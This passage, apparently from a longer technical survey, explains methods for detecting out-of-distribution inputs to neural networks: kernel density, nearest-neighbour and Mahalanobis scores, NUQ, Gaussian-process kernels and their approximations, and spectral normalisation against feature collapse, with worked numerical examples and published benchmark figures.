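| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.036 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.974 |

z = 3 is the least familiar point under all three. The density estimate is higher at z = 0.5 than at the training point because the two bumps overlap at 0.5.

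The difference is larger when the data are uneven. Suppose that 99 training inputs have a feature value of 0 and one has a value of 5, with the same kernel and noise as before. The average similarity is 0.99 at 0 and 0.01 at 5, so a density detector might well flag new inputs at 5. The posterior variance is 0.0001 at 0 and 0.0099 at 5, and both are tiny compared with the prior variance of 1. With low noise, a single training example is enough to give nearby inputs a low variance under a Gaussian process. This is desirable if the example belongs to a rare but legitimate type, and harmful if it is a corrupted image. Kernel density follows the definition of OOD based on low probability, while the low-noise variance is closer to the definition based on the support.

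Kernel density estimation assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it does assume that the density is smooth at the scale of the bandwidth h and that there are enough examples to estimate it. As with the length scale, a poor choice of h can make new inputs all look strange or all look familiar.

The number of features is a harder problem. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, trace the use of kernel density for OOD detection to work by Bishop in 1994, which had only 12 input dimensions. A modern network may have hundreds or thousands of features, so Erdil and colleagues estimate a separate one-dimensional density for each channel of each layer, from a random subset of 5,000 training images, and combine the results in a weighted sum. They learn the weights by logistic regression, using adversarial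 examples in place of OOD inputs.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that the logistic regression accounts for dependencies between channels, but a weighted sum can do so only partly. Suppose half the training inputs have features (0, 0) and the other half have (1, 1). An input with features (0, 1) is a new combination, but each value on its own occurs in half the training inputs. Its weighted sum is at least as high as the lower of the two groups' sums, so a detector that accepts both groups also accepts this input.

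### Nearest-neighbour distance

Nearest-neighbour scores use only the distance r from an input's feature vector z to its k-th closest training example, which also gives a rough density estimate. The ball of radius r around z contains k of the n training points, so the density there is roughly proportional to k/(n rᵐ), where m is the number of features. Since a larger r means a lower density, the detector can use r directly as its uncertainty score.

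In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) divide every feature vector by its length, for both training examples and new inputs. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the distance depends only on direction. They then take the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100 after trying values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data.

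A single odd training example affects this score less than it affects the posterior variance. In the uneven dataset above, an input at 5 is at distance 0 from its nearest neighbour but 5 from its second nearest. Choosing k therefore means deciding how many training examples make a type of input familiar. If a legitimate type has fewer than k training examples, its members may look OOD.

The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that equal distances mean the same thing throughout the feature space. A fixed threshold on r will flag more in-distribution inputs from a widely spread class than from a compact one. Ramalho and Miranda also tried versions of a neighbour score that used labels. One included only neighbours of the predicted class, and another ignored distance and counted the neighbours with the predicted label. The labels added little in a test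 on ImageNet with photographs of unseen classes as OOD inputs, where the AUROC was 0.816 for the plain score, 0.816 for the first variant and 0.822 for the second.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored examples with a summary of each class. It uses the mean μ_c of the feature vectors in class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

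min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance scales distance by the typical spread in each direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along an independent second one, moving 2 units from the mean gives a squared distance of 1 along the first and 16 along the second. The detector stores only the means and the covariance matrix, so it scores an input quickly even when the training set is large.

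This score is related to a Gaussian process with the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′. If Z is the matrix with the training features as its rows, a standard matrix identity turns the posterior variance into

σ² zᵀ (ZᵀZ + σ²I)⁻¹ z

This has the same form as a Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from the origin instead of a class mean, and its matrix describes the spread of all the training features together. It also grows without limit as z moves outward, whereas the RBF variance levels off at 1.

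Using the Mahalanobis score means assuming that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Real features often violate both assumptions. Sun and colleagues tested each class's features for normality, and every class failed. That alone is weak evidence against the score, because with thousands of examples such a test can reject normality over small, harmless deviations.

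Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, show that the deviations can be large enough to affect detection. They compared two ImageNet classifiers, using NINCO, a set of images from other classes, as OOD inputs. A SwinV2 classified 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, and an older vision transformer classified 84.5% correctly. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on the SwinV2 and 31.3% on the older network. The lengths of the older network's feature vectors varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts, while those of the SwinV2 varied far more, both within and between classes.

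This variation distorts the score. In SwinV2, Mahalanobis distance tended to increase with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the input was OOD. The detector therefore missed many OOD images with short feature vectors. Müller and Hein give the same explanation for its failures on very simple images, such as plain black ones, which often produce weak activations.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. With this normalisation, a measure of how far the class covariances differ from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and stayed at 0.05 for the older network. Normalisation consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks. It discards the length of the feature vector, which can help to separate OOD inputs, but they found that OOD inputs do not reliably have shorter vectors.

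Even without normalisation, the Mahalanobis score is sometimes the better choice, depending on the OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues compared it with their nearest-neighbour score on the same CIFAR-10 network and five OOD datasets. Nearest neighbours had the lower average FPR95, at 29.2% against 37.9%, but the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five datasets, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.2% against 28.0%. Its average was worse because of two sets of scene photographs, on which its FPR95 was 67.7% and 83.5%, against 18.5% and 47.8% for nearest neighbours.

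### Nadaraya–Watson estimation and NUQ

None of the scores so far estimates how ambiguous an input is. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator does this by taking a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input:

p̂(c | z) = Σ_{i: y_i = c} K_h(z − z_i) / Σ_i K_h(z − z_i)

The numerator includes only examples of class c. *Adaptive Sampling for Deep Learning via Efficient Nonparametric Proxies* (2023) derives the general form of this estimator as a ratio of two kernel density estimates, one for inputs and labels together and one for inputs alone. The ratio alone cannot detect unfamiliar inputs, because it can still be close to 1 far from the data, where both sums are tiny.

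Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, address this with a method called NUQ, which estimates how far the vote may be from the true class probabilities. They start from the probability of a wrong prediction at z and split it into two parts. The first is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, which they estimate as

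aleatoric score = 1 − max_c p̂(c | z)

The second is the additional error from having limited data. With enough data and a suitable bandwidth, the error in p̂ is approximately Gaussian, and its variance is proportional to the label variance divided by the density. This leads to

epistemic score = 2 √(2/π) τ(z), where τ²(z) = (C/n) max_c p̂(c | z)[1 − p̂(c | z)] / p̂(z)

The constant C depends on the kernel and its bandwidth. The factor √(2/π) converts a Gaussian's standard deviation into its average absolute error. Kotelevskii and colleagues use the epistemic score for OOD detection and the sum of both scores to decide when to withhold a prediction.

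The derivation assumes that an input's class probabilities are the same in training and in use, so that only the mix of inputs changes. This covers covariate shift but not semantic shift, since an image of a house number has no correct probabilities among the CIFAR classes. When Kotelevskii and colleagues use NUQ on house numbers, they therefore rely on the density term working outside the derivation's assumptions.

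The theory also requires the bandwidth h to shrink as the dataset grows, while the product n hᵐ becomes large. Each time h is halved, keeping that product constant takes 2ᵐ times as many examples, which for 512 features is a factor of about 10¹⁵⁴. No dataset can grow that much, so NUQ has to be justified empirically on such features. In practice, Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the bandwidth that gives the best classification accuracy on in-distribution data, and they acknowledge that this assumes the same bandwidth will suit OOD detection. They also sum over only the nearest neighbours. In a test on 75,000 ImageNet images, about 20 neighbours were enough for near-optimal results.

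NUQ can use either a kernel estimate or a Gaussian for each class as its density p̂(z). On CIFAR-100 the Gaussians worked better and performed almost the same as the feature density of Mukhoti and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.896 on house numbers. On ImageNet the kernel estimate worked better, and NUQ reached AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.824 on two OOD datasets, compared with 0.801 and 0.741 for Mukhoti and colleagues' method. The paper's text and table differ on which dataset gave the 0.995. The Gaussian method also did poorly on some text datasets with few training examples, sometimes worse than softmax confidence.

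Unlike the regression variance, NUQ's epistemic score depends on the labels. In the worked example, which has one training point from each class, the density is 12 times lower at z = 3 than at z = 0.5, but the score is only about 1.8 times as high. The vote is evenly split at z = 0.5 and 92% for one class at z = 3, so the label variance falls from 0.25 to 0.07, which offsets much of the drop in density. If both training points had the same label, the label variance and the epistemic score would be 0 everywhere. In a large dataset, if the algorithm sums over only the nearest neighbours and they all share one label, the published formula gives an OOD input an epistemic score of 0, however far away those neighbours are.

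## Choosing the kernel and making it affordable

Posterior variance, kernel density and kernel PCA can all give useless scores if the kernel doesn't suit the data, even when the calculation is exact. Bayesian inference need not make a model uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, as D'Angelo and Henning show with a model that has only two possible functions. Once the data rule one out, no uncertainty remains anywhere. People often expect otherwise, so an unsuitable kernel is easiest to overlook with posterior variance.

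A Gaussian process can fail in the same way. With a single feature, the kernel k(z, z′) = zz′ allows only straight lines through the origin. One noise-free observation at z = 1 fixes the line, so the posterior variance is 0 even at z = 1,000. With an RBF kernel of length scale l = 1, the variance at z = 1,000 stays at its prior value of 1 after the same observation. Inference is exact in both cases, so the difference in variance comes from the prior.

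### Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes

A neural network's architecture also implies a kernel. Suppose the weights are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance inversely proportional to the layer's width. The network's output is then a sum of small random terms, one per hidden unit. As the number of units grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian, so the network becomes a Gaussian process. Up to constants, its kernel for two inputs is the product of a hidden unit's activations at those inputs, averaged over the random weights. For a deeper network, the same calculation is repeated layer by layer.

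For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and a convenient choice of weight variance, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ c(θ), with c(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians. The factor c(θ) is 1 when the inputs point the same way, 0.32 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they point in opposite directions. After one noise-free training example, the variance at an input x is

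‖x‖² [1 − c(θ)²]

An input in the same direction as the training example but a hundred times as long has a variance of 0. A perpendicular input has a variance of 0.009 if its length is 0.1 and 90 if its length is 10. The score therefore depends on an input's direction and length instead of its distance from the data. With biases, the variance in the first case is no longer exactly 0, but D'Angelo and Henning found that the prior variance still varied across inputs and the kernel values still did not track distance. Both problems break the analogy between posterior variance and density.

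The growing variance does not fully cure the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data either. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, study Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. With two classes, the predicted probability is approximately

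1 / [1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))]

where m is the mean of the output and v its variance. When an input moves outward by a factor α, m grows like α and v like α² in a network with finitely many ReLU units. If m = 2α and v = α², the probability levels off at 0.96 instead of falling to 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues reach 0.5 with a different infinite network, which has ReLU units switching on at regular intervals all the way outward, so that v grows like α³. Infinite width alone is not enough, since the variance of the ReLU kernel above also grows only like α².

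### RBF, ReLU and cosine kernels compared

D'Angelo and Henning used regression to compare kernels on 20 training points from two round clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty was also low in places without data, although the model fitted the training points well.

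A network with cosine units gave almost the same uncertainty estimates as the RBF kernel, because its own kernel is the sum of an RBF term, a constant, and a term that is usually small. The RBF term has length scale √(d/σ_w²), where d is the number of inputs and σ_w² sets the weight variance. D'Angelo and Henning also sampled the weights of finite networks, and even at moderate widths the uncertainty resembled that of the matching Gaussian process.

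Their results on images are less favourable to the RBF kernel. They fitted each kernel to the pixels of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and used either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The table gives averages over five pairs of digits, with the cosine networks' weight variances converted to length scales.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
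| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine, l ≈ 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine, l ≈ 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine, l ≈ 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel, which looked unsuitable in two dimensions, did as well as the RBF kernel on other digits and slightly better on clothing. But a good AUROC on these datasets does not mean that the ReLU kernel's variance follows the data. When D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of pixel space for the points where the kernel was most certain, they found images that barely looked like digits.

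Other researchers have reported more encouraging results for infinite networks. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) found that the uncertainty of the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network correlated closely with its prediction error, though this was on familiar test images and did not test OOD detection. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian process for its infinitely wide version. The process was more accurate, at 60.9% against 57.6%. Its average confidence on OOD images was also lower, at 0.46 against 0.72 for house numbers and 0.47 against 0.81 for CIFAR-100.

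Lower confidence on OOD inputs helps a detector only if confidence on familiar inputs stays higher. Adlam and colleagues also report the calibration error, which limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy. Average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was therefore between 0.58 and 0.64 for the process and at most 0.86 for the network. The drop from CIFAR-10 to house numbers was 0.12 to 0.18 for the process and at most 0.14 for the network. The process was better calibrated, but these averages do not show that it would be a much better detector.

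### Does good generalisation weaken detection?

D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict. Generalising well from few examples requires prior knowledge that rules out functions, while high uncertainty far from the data requires that many functions remain possible there. They illustrate this with 35 noisy observations of a sine wave between 0 and 12.5. A periodic kernel, which assumes that the function repeats, had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic kernel gave low uncertainty far outside the observed range, where the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty.

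If the wave continues to x = 100, the periodic kernel's low variance there is justified, and it is a failure only when the goal is to detect that x = 100 lies outside the data. The conflict arises because the kernel assumes periodicity for all inputs, so the example does not establish a general trade-off. Multiplying the periodic kernel by an RBF kernel with a length scale of 20 limits that assumption. Points one period apart then keep 95% of their similarity, while the similarity between x = 100 and the nearest observation falls below 0.0001, so the variance there returns to its prior value.

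The digit experiments do not show a consistent trade-off either. The ReLU kernel had the lowest accuracy and the highest AUROC on clothing, which fits the predicted trade-off. But the RBF kernel with l = 1 was worse than the one with l = 5 in every column, and all the accuracies are within 0.7 percentage points of each other. In a detector, any trade-off matters less for the prediction if the network supplies the label and the Gaussian process supplies only the score, though the Gaussian process still depends on features the network learned for classification.

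### Choosing the length scale

Suppose that there are two training inputs, at 0 and 5, from different classes, and that new inputs from the first class typically fall about 1 away from its training example. A new input at −1 is then in-distribution, and one at 2.5, halfway between the classes, is OOD. With an RBF kernel and σ² = 0.01, the posterior variances are:

| Length scale | Familiar input at −1 | OOD input at 2.5 |
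| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.036 |

Only the middle length scale clearly separates the two inputs. At the shortest, neither input is similar to any training example, so both look new. At the longest, the two training examples together account for almost all the variance at both inputs, including the one in the gap.

The best length scale also depends on which OOD inputs the detector must detect. In D'Angelo and Henning's results, the AUROC on clothing rises steadily with the length scale across the RBF and cosine kernels, from 0.893 at l = 1 to 0.993 at l ≈ 28. On other digits it peaks at l ≈ 2.8 and then declines slightly. Near inputs such as other digits may therefore need a shorter length scale than far inputs such as clothing, but the differences on other digits are small and the results varied considerably between pairs of digits.

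Finding a length scale that works gets harder as the number of features grows. If an input has m independent features, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random inputs has a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of √(8m). For 512 features, these are 1,024 and 64, so nearly all pairs are about 32 apart, give or take 1. With a length scale of l = 1, the similarity between typical inputs is around 10⁻²²², which is effectively 0. With l = 32, most similarities are between 0.59 and 0.63.

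This loss of contrast can hide an anomaly. If one feature is 5 standard deviations from its mean and the rest are normal, the expected squared distance rises by only 24, well within the ordinary spread of 64. Kernels still work on network features because real features are strongly correlated and vary mainly along far fewer than 512 directions. Along those directions, differences between inputs can be large compared with the random spread.

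### The Cosine-Gaussian kernel

Fang and colleagues designed a kernel specifically for features from a trained network. It first divides each feature vector by its length and then applies an RBF kernel, which they call a Gaussian kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ ‖z/‖z‖ − z′/‖z′‖‖²) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the two feature vectors, and γ = 1/2l² sets the length scale. This similarity depends only on the angle, as does the ReLU kernel's factor c(θ), but it gives every input the same prior variance of 1, which the full ReLU kernel does not.

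They normalise features because in-distribution and OOD features often differ in length. Principal component analysis subtracts the training mean from every input, and the difference in length makes this mean a poor centre for OOD features. Dividing by length brings the in-distribution and OOD means closer together. Another, simpler reason to normalise is that, without centring, the reconstruction error is proportional to the length of the feature vector, so an OOD input with weak activations would get a small error whatever direction its features point in. Müller and Hein found a similar problem with the Mahalanobis score.

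The Gaussian step uses distance because distance remains informative after normalisation. Sun and colleagues had already detected OOD inputs using distances between normalised features, and Fang and colleagues found that in-distribution features cluster more tightly after normalisation. Its RBF kernel preserves this information, whereas cosine similarity alone gives only a linear method on the normalised features.

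In tests with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ordinary principal component analysis had an average FPR95 of 84.4% over four OOD datasets. Normalisation alone lowered this to 58.4%, and adding the Gaussian kernel lowered it further, to 48.6% or 38.2% depending on the approximation. On images of textures, however, adding the kernel raised FPR95 from 8.3% with normalisation alone to 9.0% or 13.2%.

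Normalisation also makes γ easier to choose, because the squared distance between two normalised vectors is at most 4. Fang and colleagues still found that γ needed careful tuning. When they instead fitted it by training a Gaussian process to predict the ImageNet labels, FPR95 fell by about another 6 percentage points under both approximations. Fitting γ this way needs no OOD examples, so developers can do it without guessing what inputs the detector will receive.

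### What the exact calculation costs

With n training examples, a Gaussian process's table of pairwise similarities takes memory proportional to n², and solving the equations that use it takes time proportional to n³. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, put the practical limit of the direct method at a few thousand training examples. Computers have improved since, but doubling the training set still multiplies memory by four and time by eight.

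For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, at 4 bytes per number, the table would take about 6.6 terabytes, and n³ is about 2 × 10¹⁸. Exact kernel PCA has the same memory and compute requirements, because it computes the eigenvectors of the same table.

Random Fourier features and the Nyström method avoid the table by replacing the kernel with an explicit mapping Φ. It turns each feature vector into M numbers, where M is much smaller than n, so that

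Φ(z)ᵀΦ(z′) ≈ k(z, z′)

Kernel PCA then becomes ordinary principal component analysis on the mapped vectors:

1. Normalise each training feature vector and apply Φ.
2. Compute the mean μ and the M-by-M covariance matrix of the mapped vectors.
3. Keep the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U.
4. For a new input, compute v = Φ(z) − μ.
5. Use the length of v − UUᵀv, the part that the retained directions cannot reproduce, as the uncertainty score.

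After the first three steps, the detector no longer needs the training images. In Fang and colleagues' ImageNet test, scoring an input by its nearest neighbours took about 16 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes of storage. Kernel PCA took less than half a millisecond and under 100 megabytes with either mapping.

### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features approximate a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Such a kernel can be written as an average of cosine waves with random frequencies. For the RBF kernel, the frequencies follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/l² in each coordinate, so a shorter length scale means faster waves. The method has three steps:

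1. Draw M random frequency vectors ω_i from this distribution and M random phases u_i between 0 and 2π.
2. Map each input to the M numbers √(2/M) cos(ω_iᵀz + u_i).
3. Use the inner product of two mapped inputs in place of their kernel value.

On average this inner product equals the kernel exactly, but a finite M leaves random error. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) derives the size of the error for a version that uses a sine and a cosine for each frequency. If Δ is the difference between two inputs, the variance of the approximate kernel is

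[1 + k(2Δ) − 2k(Δ)²] / M

This variance is 0 for identical inputs and rises to 1/M for distant ones. With the 4,096 features that Fang and colleagues used, two inputs with a true similarity of 0 get an estimated similarity of about 0.016 above or below 0.

For a Gaussian process, there is a more serious problem than this noise. The exact RBF process can always find new functions that agree with the data and differ elsewhere. After the mapping, the model has only M adjustable weights, and enough data can fix them all. Suppose that the training examples are spread evenly over the M directions. The posterior variance is then the same at every input:

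σ² / (n/M + σ²)

For ImageNet with M = 4,096 and σ² = 0.01, the variance would be 0.00003 if the training data were spread evenly, even for an input unlike anything in the training set. Real data are spread unevenly, so the variance stays higher in some directions, but it can still be far too low.

*Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017) shows that with 1,000 random features, the error bars were reasonable after 100 observations but had degraded badly after 1,000, an effect it calls "variance starvation". *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) explains that Fourier features efficiently represent only processes that behave the same way everywhere. The prior has this property, but the posterior generally doesn't, because its variance is small near the data and larger elsewhere. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making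 in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) calls the name "variance starvation" misleading because the error bars can be far too wide as well as too narrow.

Kernel PCA does not compute this variance, but having only M directions limits it too. If it keeps nearly all of them, it can reconstruct almost any input, familiar or not. This may be why Fang and colleagues got their best results with random Fourier features when they kept only enough directions to explain a moderate share of the variance.

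### The Nyström method

The Nyström method builds its mapping from M training examples, called landmarks:

1. Choose the landmarks and compute the M-by-M table of similarities between them.
2. Decompose the table into its eigenvectors, the columns of V, and its eigenvalues, the diagonal entries of Λ.
3. For any input, list its similarities to the M landmarks and multiply the list by Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ.

The resulting kernel is exact when at least one of the two inputs is a landmark. For other pairs, it captures only the part of the similarity that the landmarks account for.

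Fang and colleagues use the 2,048 training images with the lowest energy as landmarks. They define energy with the opposite sign to Liu and colleagues, so these images have unusually small logits, and Liu and colleagues' score would rate them as the most OOD-like in the training set. Fang and colleagues argue that random sampling would choose mostly typical images and leave gaps near the edge of the training distribution. Familiar images in those gaps would get large reconstruction errors, so the detector would need a higher threshold and would accept more OOD inputs.

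In Fang and colleagues' ImageNet test, the choice of landmarks had a large effect on FPR95, which was 38.2% with low-energy landmarks, 49.9% with random ones and 58.2% with high-energy ones. Random Fourier features reached 48.6% with twice as many dimensions. Fang and colleagues credit the Nyström method's advantage over random Fourier features to its use of the training data, but with random landmarks it had no advantage in FPR95. Most of the gain seems to come from selecting images near the boundary. However, images with small logits may include mislabelled or corrupted ones, and the detector would then treat similar inputs as in-distribution.

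The approximation can reverse the score for inputs far from all the landmarks, making them appear in-distribution. An input with no similarity to any landmark maps to a vector of zeros. In kernel PCA, its reconstruction error then depends only on the training mean, so the error is not guaranteed to be large. Normalisation reduces this risk by limiting how far apart two inputs can be.

The results without normalisation fit this explanation. With a Laplacian kernel, which uses a different measure of distance, the Nyström version had an AUROC of 0.39, so OOD images tended to get smaller errors than familiar ones. For the Gaussian kernel without normalisation, the published AUROC is 0.35 and the FPR95 is 38.2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an FPR95 of 38.2% means catching about 62% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.58.

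### Inducing points

Inducing points approximate the Gaussian process itself and so provide a posterior variance. The user chooses M inputs, which need not be training examples, and assumes that the training data can affect a prediction only through the function's values at these points. All n training examples help estimate those M values. Setting up the model takes time proportional to nM² instead of n³, and each variance then takes time proportional to M². For ImageNet with 2,048 inducing points, the setup requires about 390,000 times less computation than the exact calculation.

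Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen show that two versions of this method can have very different variances even though they require the same amount of computation and make the same predictions. The subset of regressors uses the Nyström kernel everywhere, including for the prior variance of the new input, while the deterministic training conditional keeps that prior variance exact.

Suppose the only training example is at z = 0 and is also the only inducing point, with an RBF kernel, l = 1 and σ² = 0.01. At z = 0, the subset of regressors and the deterministic training conditional both give a variance of 0.0099. At z = 3, the subset of regressors gives 0.000001 and the deterministic training conditional gives 0.9999. A detector based on the subset of regressors would therefore rate the distant input as more familiar than the training example. *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance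 Vector Machines* (2020) finds that other models built from a fixed set of localised functions also have the highest variance near the data, with the variance falling to zero far away.

The corrected variance returns to its prior value far from the inducing points, as a detector needs, but it measures distance from those points and not from all the training data. In the uneven dataset with 99 training inputs at 0 and one at 5, the exact variance at 5 is close to 0. If the only inducing point is at 0, the approximate variance at 5 is almost 1, so the detector would flag every new input of that rare type. Adding more inducing points reduces these false alarms only if some of them fall near the rare examples, so it is worth checking the variance on small classes and unusual training images before setting a threshold.

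## Training the network so that distances between features keep their meaning

If a network gives two inputs the same features, no kernel can separate them. Preventing this feature collapse requires changing how the network learns its features. DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU try to prevent it or rely on a network trained to prevent it, and each needs only one network and one pass per input. Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ, DUE and DDU in the top tier for OOD detection with little compute.

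### Why ordinary training merges unlike inputs

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, gave feature collapse its name and explained it with a small example. Each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. The best possible classifier uses only x₁, so a network can drop x₂ from its features without losing accuracy. The input (1, 1000) then has the same features as (1, 0). It lies a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but a kernel detector would consider it familiar.

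Whether the detector should flag this input depends on what x₂ measures. A value of 1,000 matters if x₂ is a medical test result, but the network is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data look the same in both cases, so they are not enough to decide whether to flag the input.

Ordinary training also distorts the features it keeps. As it continues to raise confidence, it stretches the feature space along the directions that separate the classes. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that this makes features overly sensitive to changes in a few directions and insensitive to other meaningful changes.

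In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the effect in two dimensions. They trained networks to separate two round clusters, then gave them a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network's features fell almost on a single line, and one point from an empty region landed on top of a class. A network with skip connections and limits on its weights kept the points in roughly their original arrangement.

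Mukhoti and colleagues found similar overlap in image networks. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without skip connections, the feature densities of clothing images overlapped those of the training digits. A ResNet-18 with skip connections and limited weights separated them better, though this comparison changes the architecture as well as the limit on the weights.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

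Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from what a classifier ought to predict on unfamiliar inputs. Outside the training distribution, the training data say nothing about the labels. If the aim is to limit the worst possible loss, the best prediction there is an even split, with probability 1/K for each of K classes. The overall prediction should then be

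P(in) × p(class | in) + P(out) × 1/K

where P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that the input is in-distribution and OOD. Suppose a ten-class network assigns 0.9 to "truck" and the input has an even chance of being OOD. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

This rule is conservative. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a pickup truck is OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, but "truck" is still a sensible answer. The rule also requires an estimate of P(in), so the model needs distance awareness, meaning that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

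Liu, Lin and colleagues define that distance as an average over all training examples. They present a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as satisfying this definition, but taken literally, it does not. In the length-scale example, with training inputs at 0 and 5, the average unsquared distance is 2.5 both at 0 and halfway between the inputs, but at l = 1 the posterior variance is 0.01 at 0 and 0.996 at the halfway point. The variance depends mainly on nearby training examples, which makes it more useful for a detector than the average distance.

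A network needs two things to be distance-aware. Its output layer must respond to distances between features, and those distances must reflect distances between inputs. The bi-Lipschitz condition makes the second requirement precise:

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

for all inputs x and x′, where h(x) is the feature vector, d is the distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants.

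The lower bound rules out feature collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features at least 5 apart. The upper bound prevents a small change to the input, such as faint camera noise, from moving the features a long way and causing a false alarm. The upper bound alone is not enough, since a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it for any L₂.

The ratio of the two constants matters more than their size. Multiplying all features by 2 doubles both L₁ and L₂, but doubling the kernel's length scale cancels the effect. The features preserve relative distances well if L₂/L₁ is close to 1, while a very large ratio means the condition allows almost any distortion.

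### Residual blocks and spectral normalisation

Residual networks provide a way to get both bounds. A residual block adds the output of a branch g to the block's own input, giving x + g(x). Suppose the branch has a Lipschitz constant of α, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of α. The distance between the block's outputs is then at least d − αd and at most d + αd. For n blocks in a row, the bounds multiply:

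L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

With ten blocks and α = 0.9, L₁ is 10⁻¹⁰ and L₂ is about 613. These bounds allow two inputs one unit apart to have features that are practically identical or hundreds of units apart. With α = 0.1 the bounds are a useful 0.35 and 2.6, but each block then barely changes its input, which limits what the network can learn. The formal guarantee is too weak to justify the method at values of α that allow flexible learning, so the case for using it depends on experimental results.

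Spectral normalisation limits α through the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. At each training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Multiply a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and use the result to estimate the spectral norm λ.
2. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, multiply the matrix by c/λ.

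If the limit c is 0.9, for example, a matrix with a norm of 3 is multiplied by 0.3. ReLU units never increase distances, so a branch with one layer limited this way has a Lipschitz constant of at most c.

Real networks don't meet the conditions of the theorem. It requires inputs and features to have the same number of dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the Wide ResNet in several of these studies has 640 features. A continuous mapping to fewer dimensions must give some different images identical features. Developers also tune c, and at c = 1 or above, the lower bound is no longer positive, so it doesn't prevent different images from having identical features.

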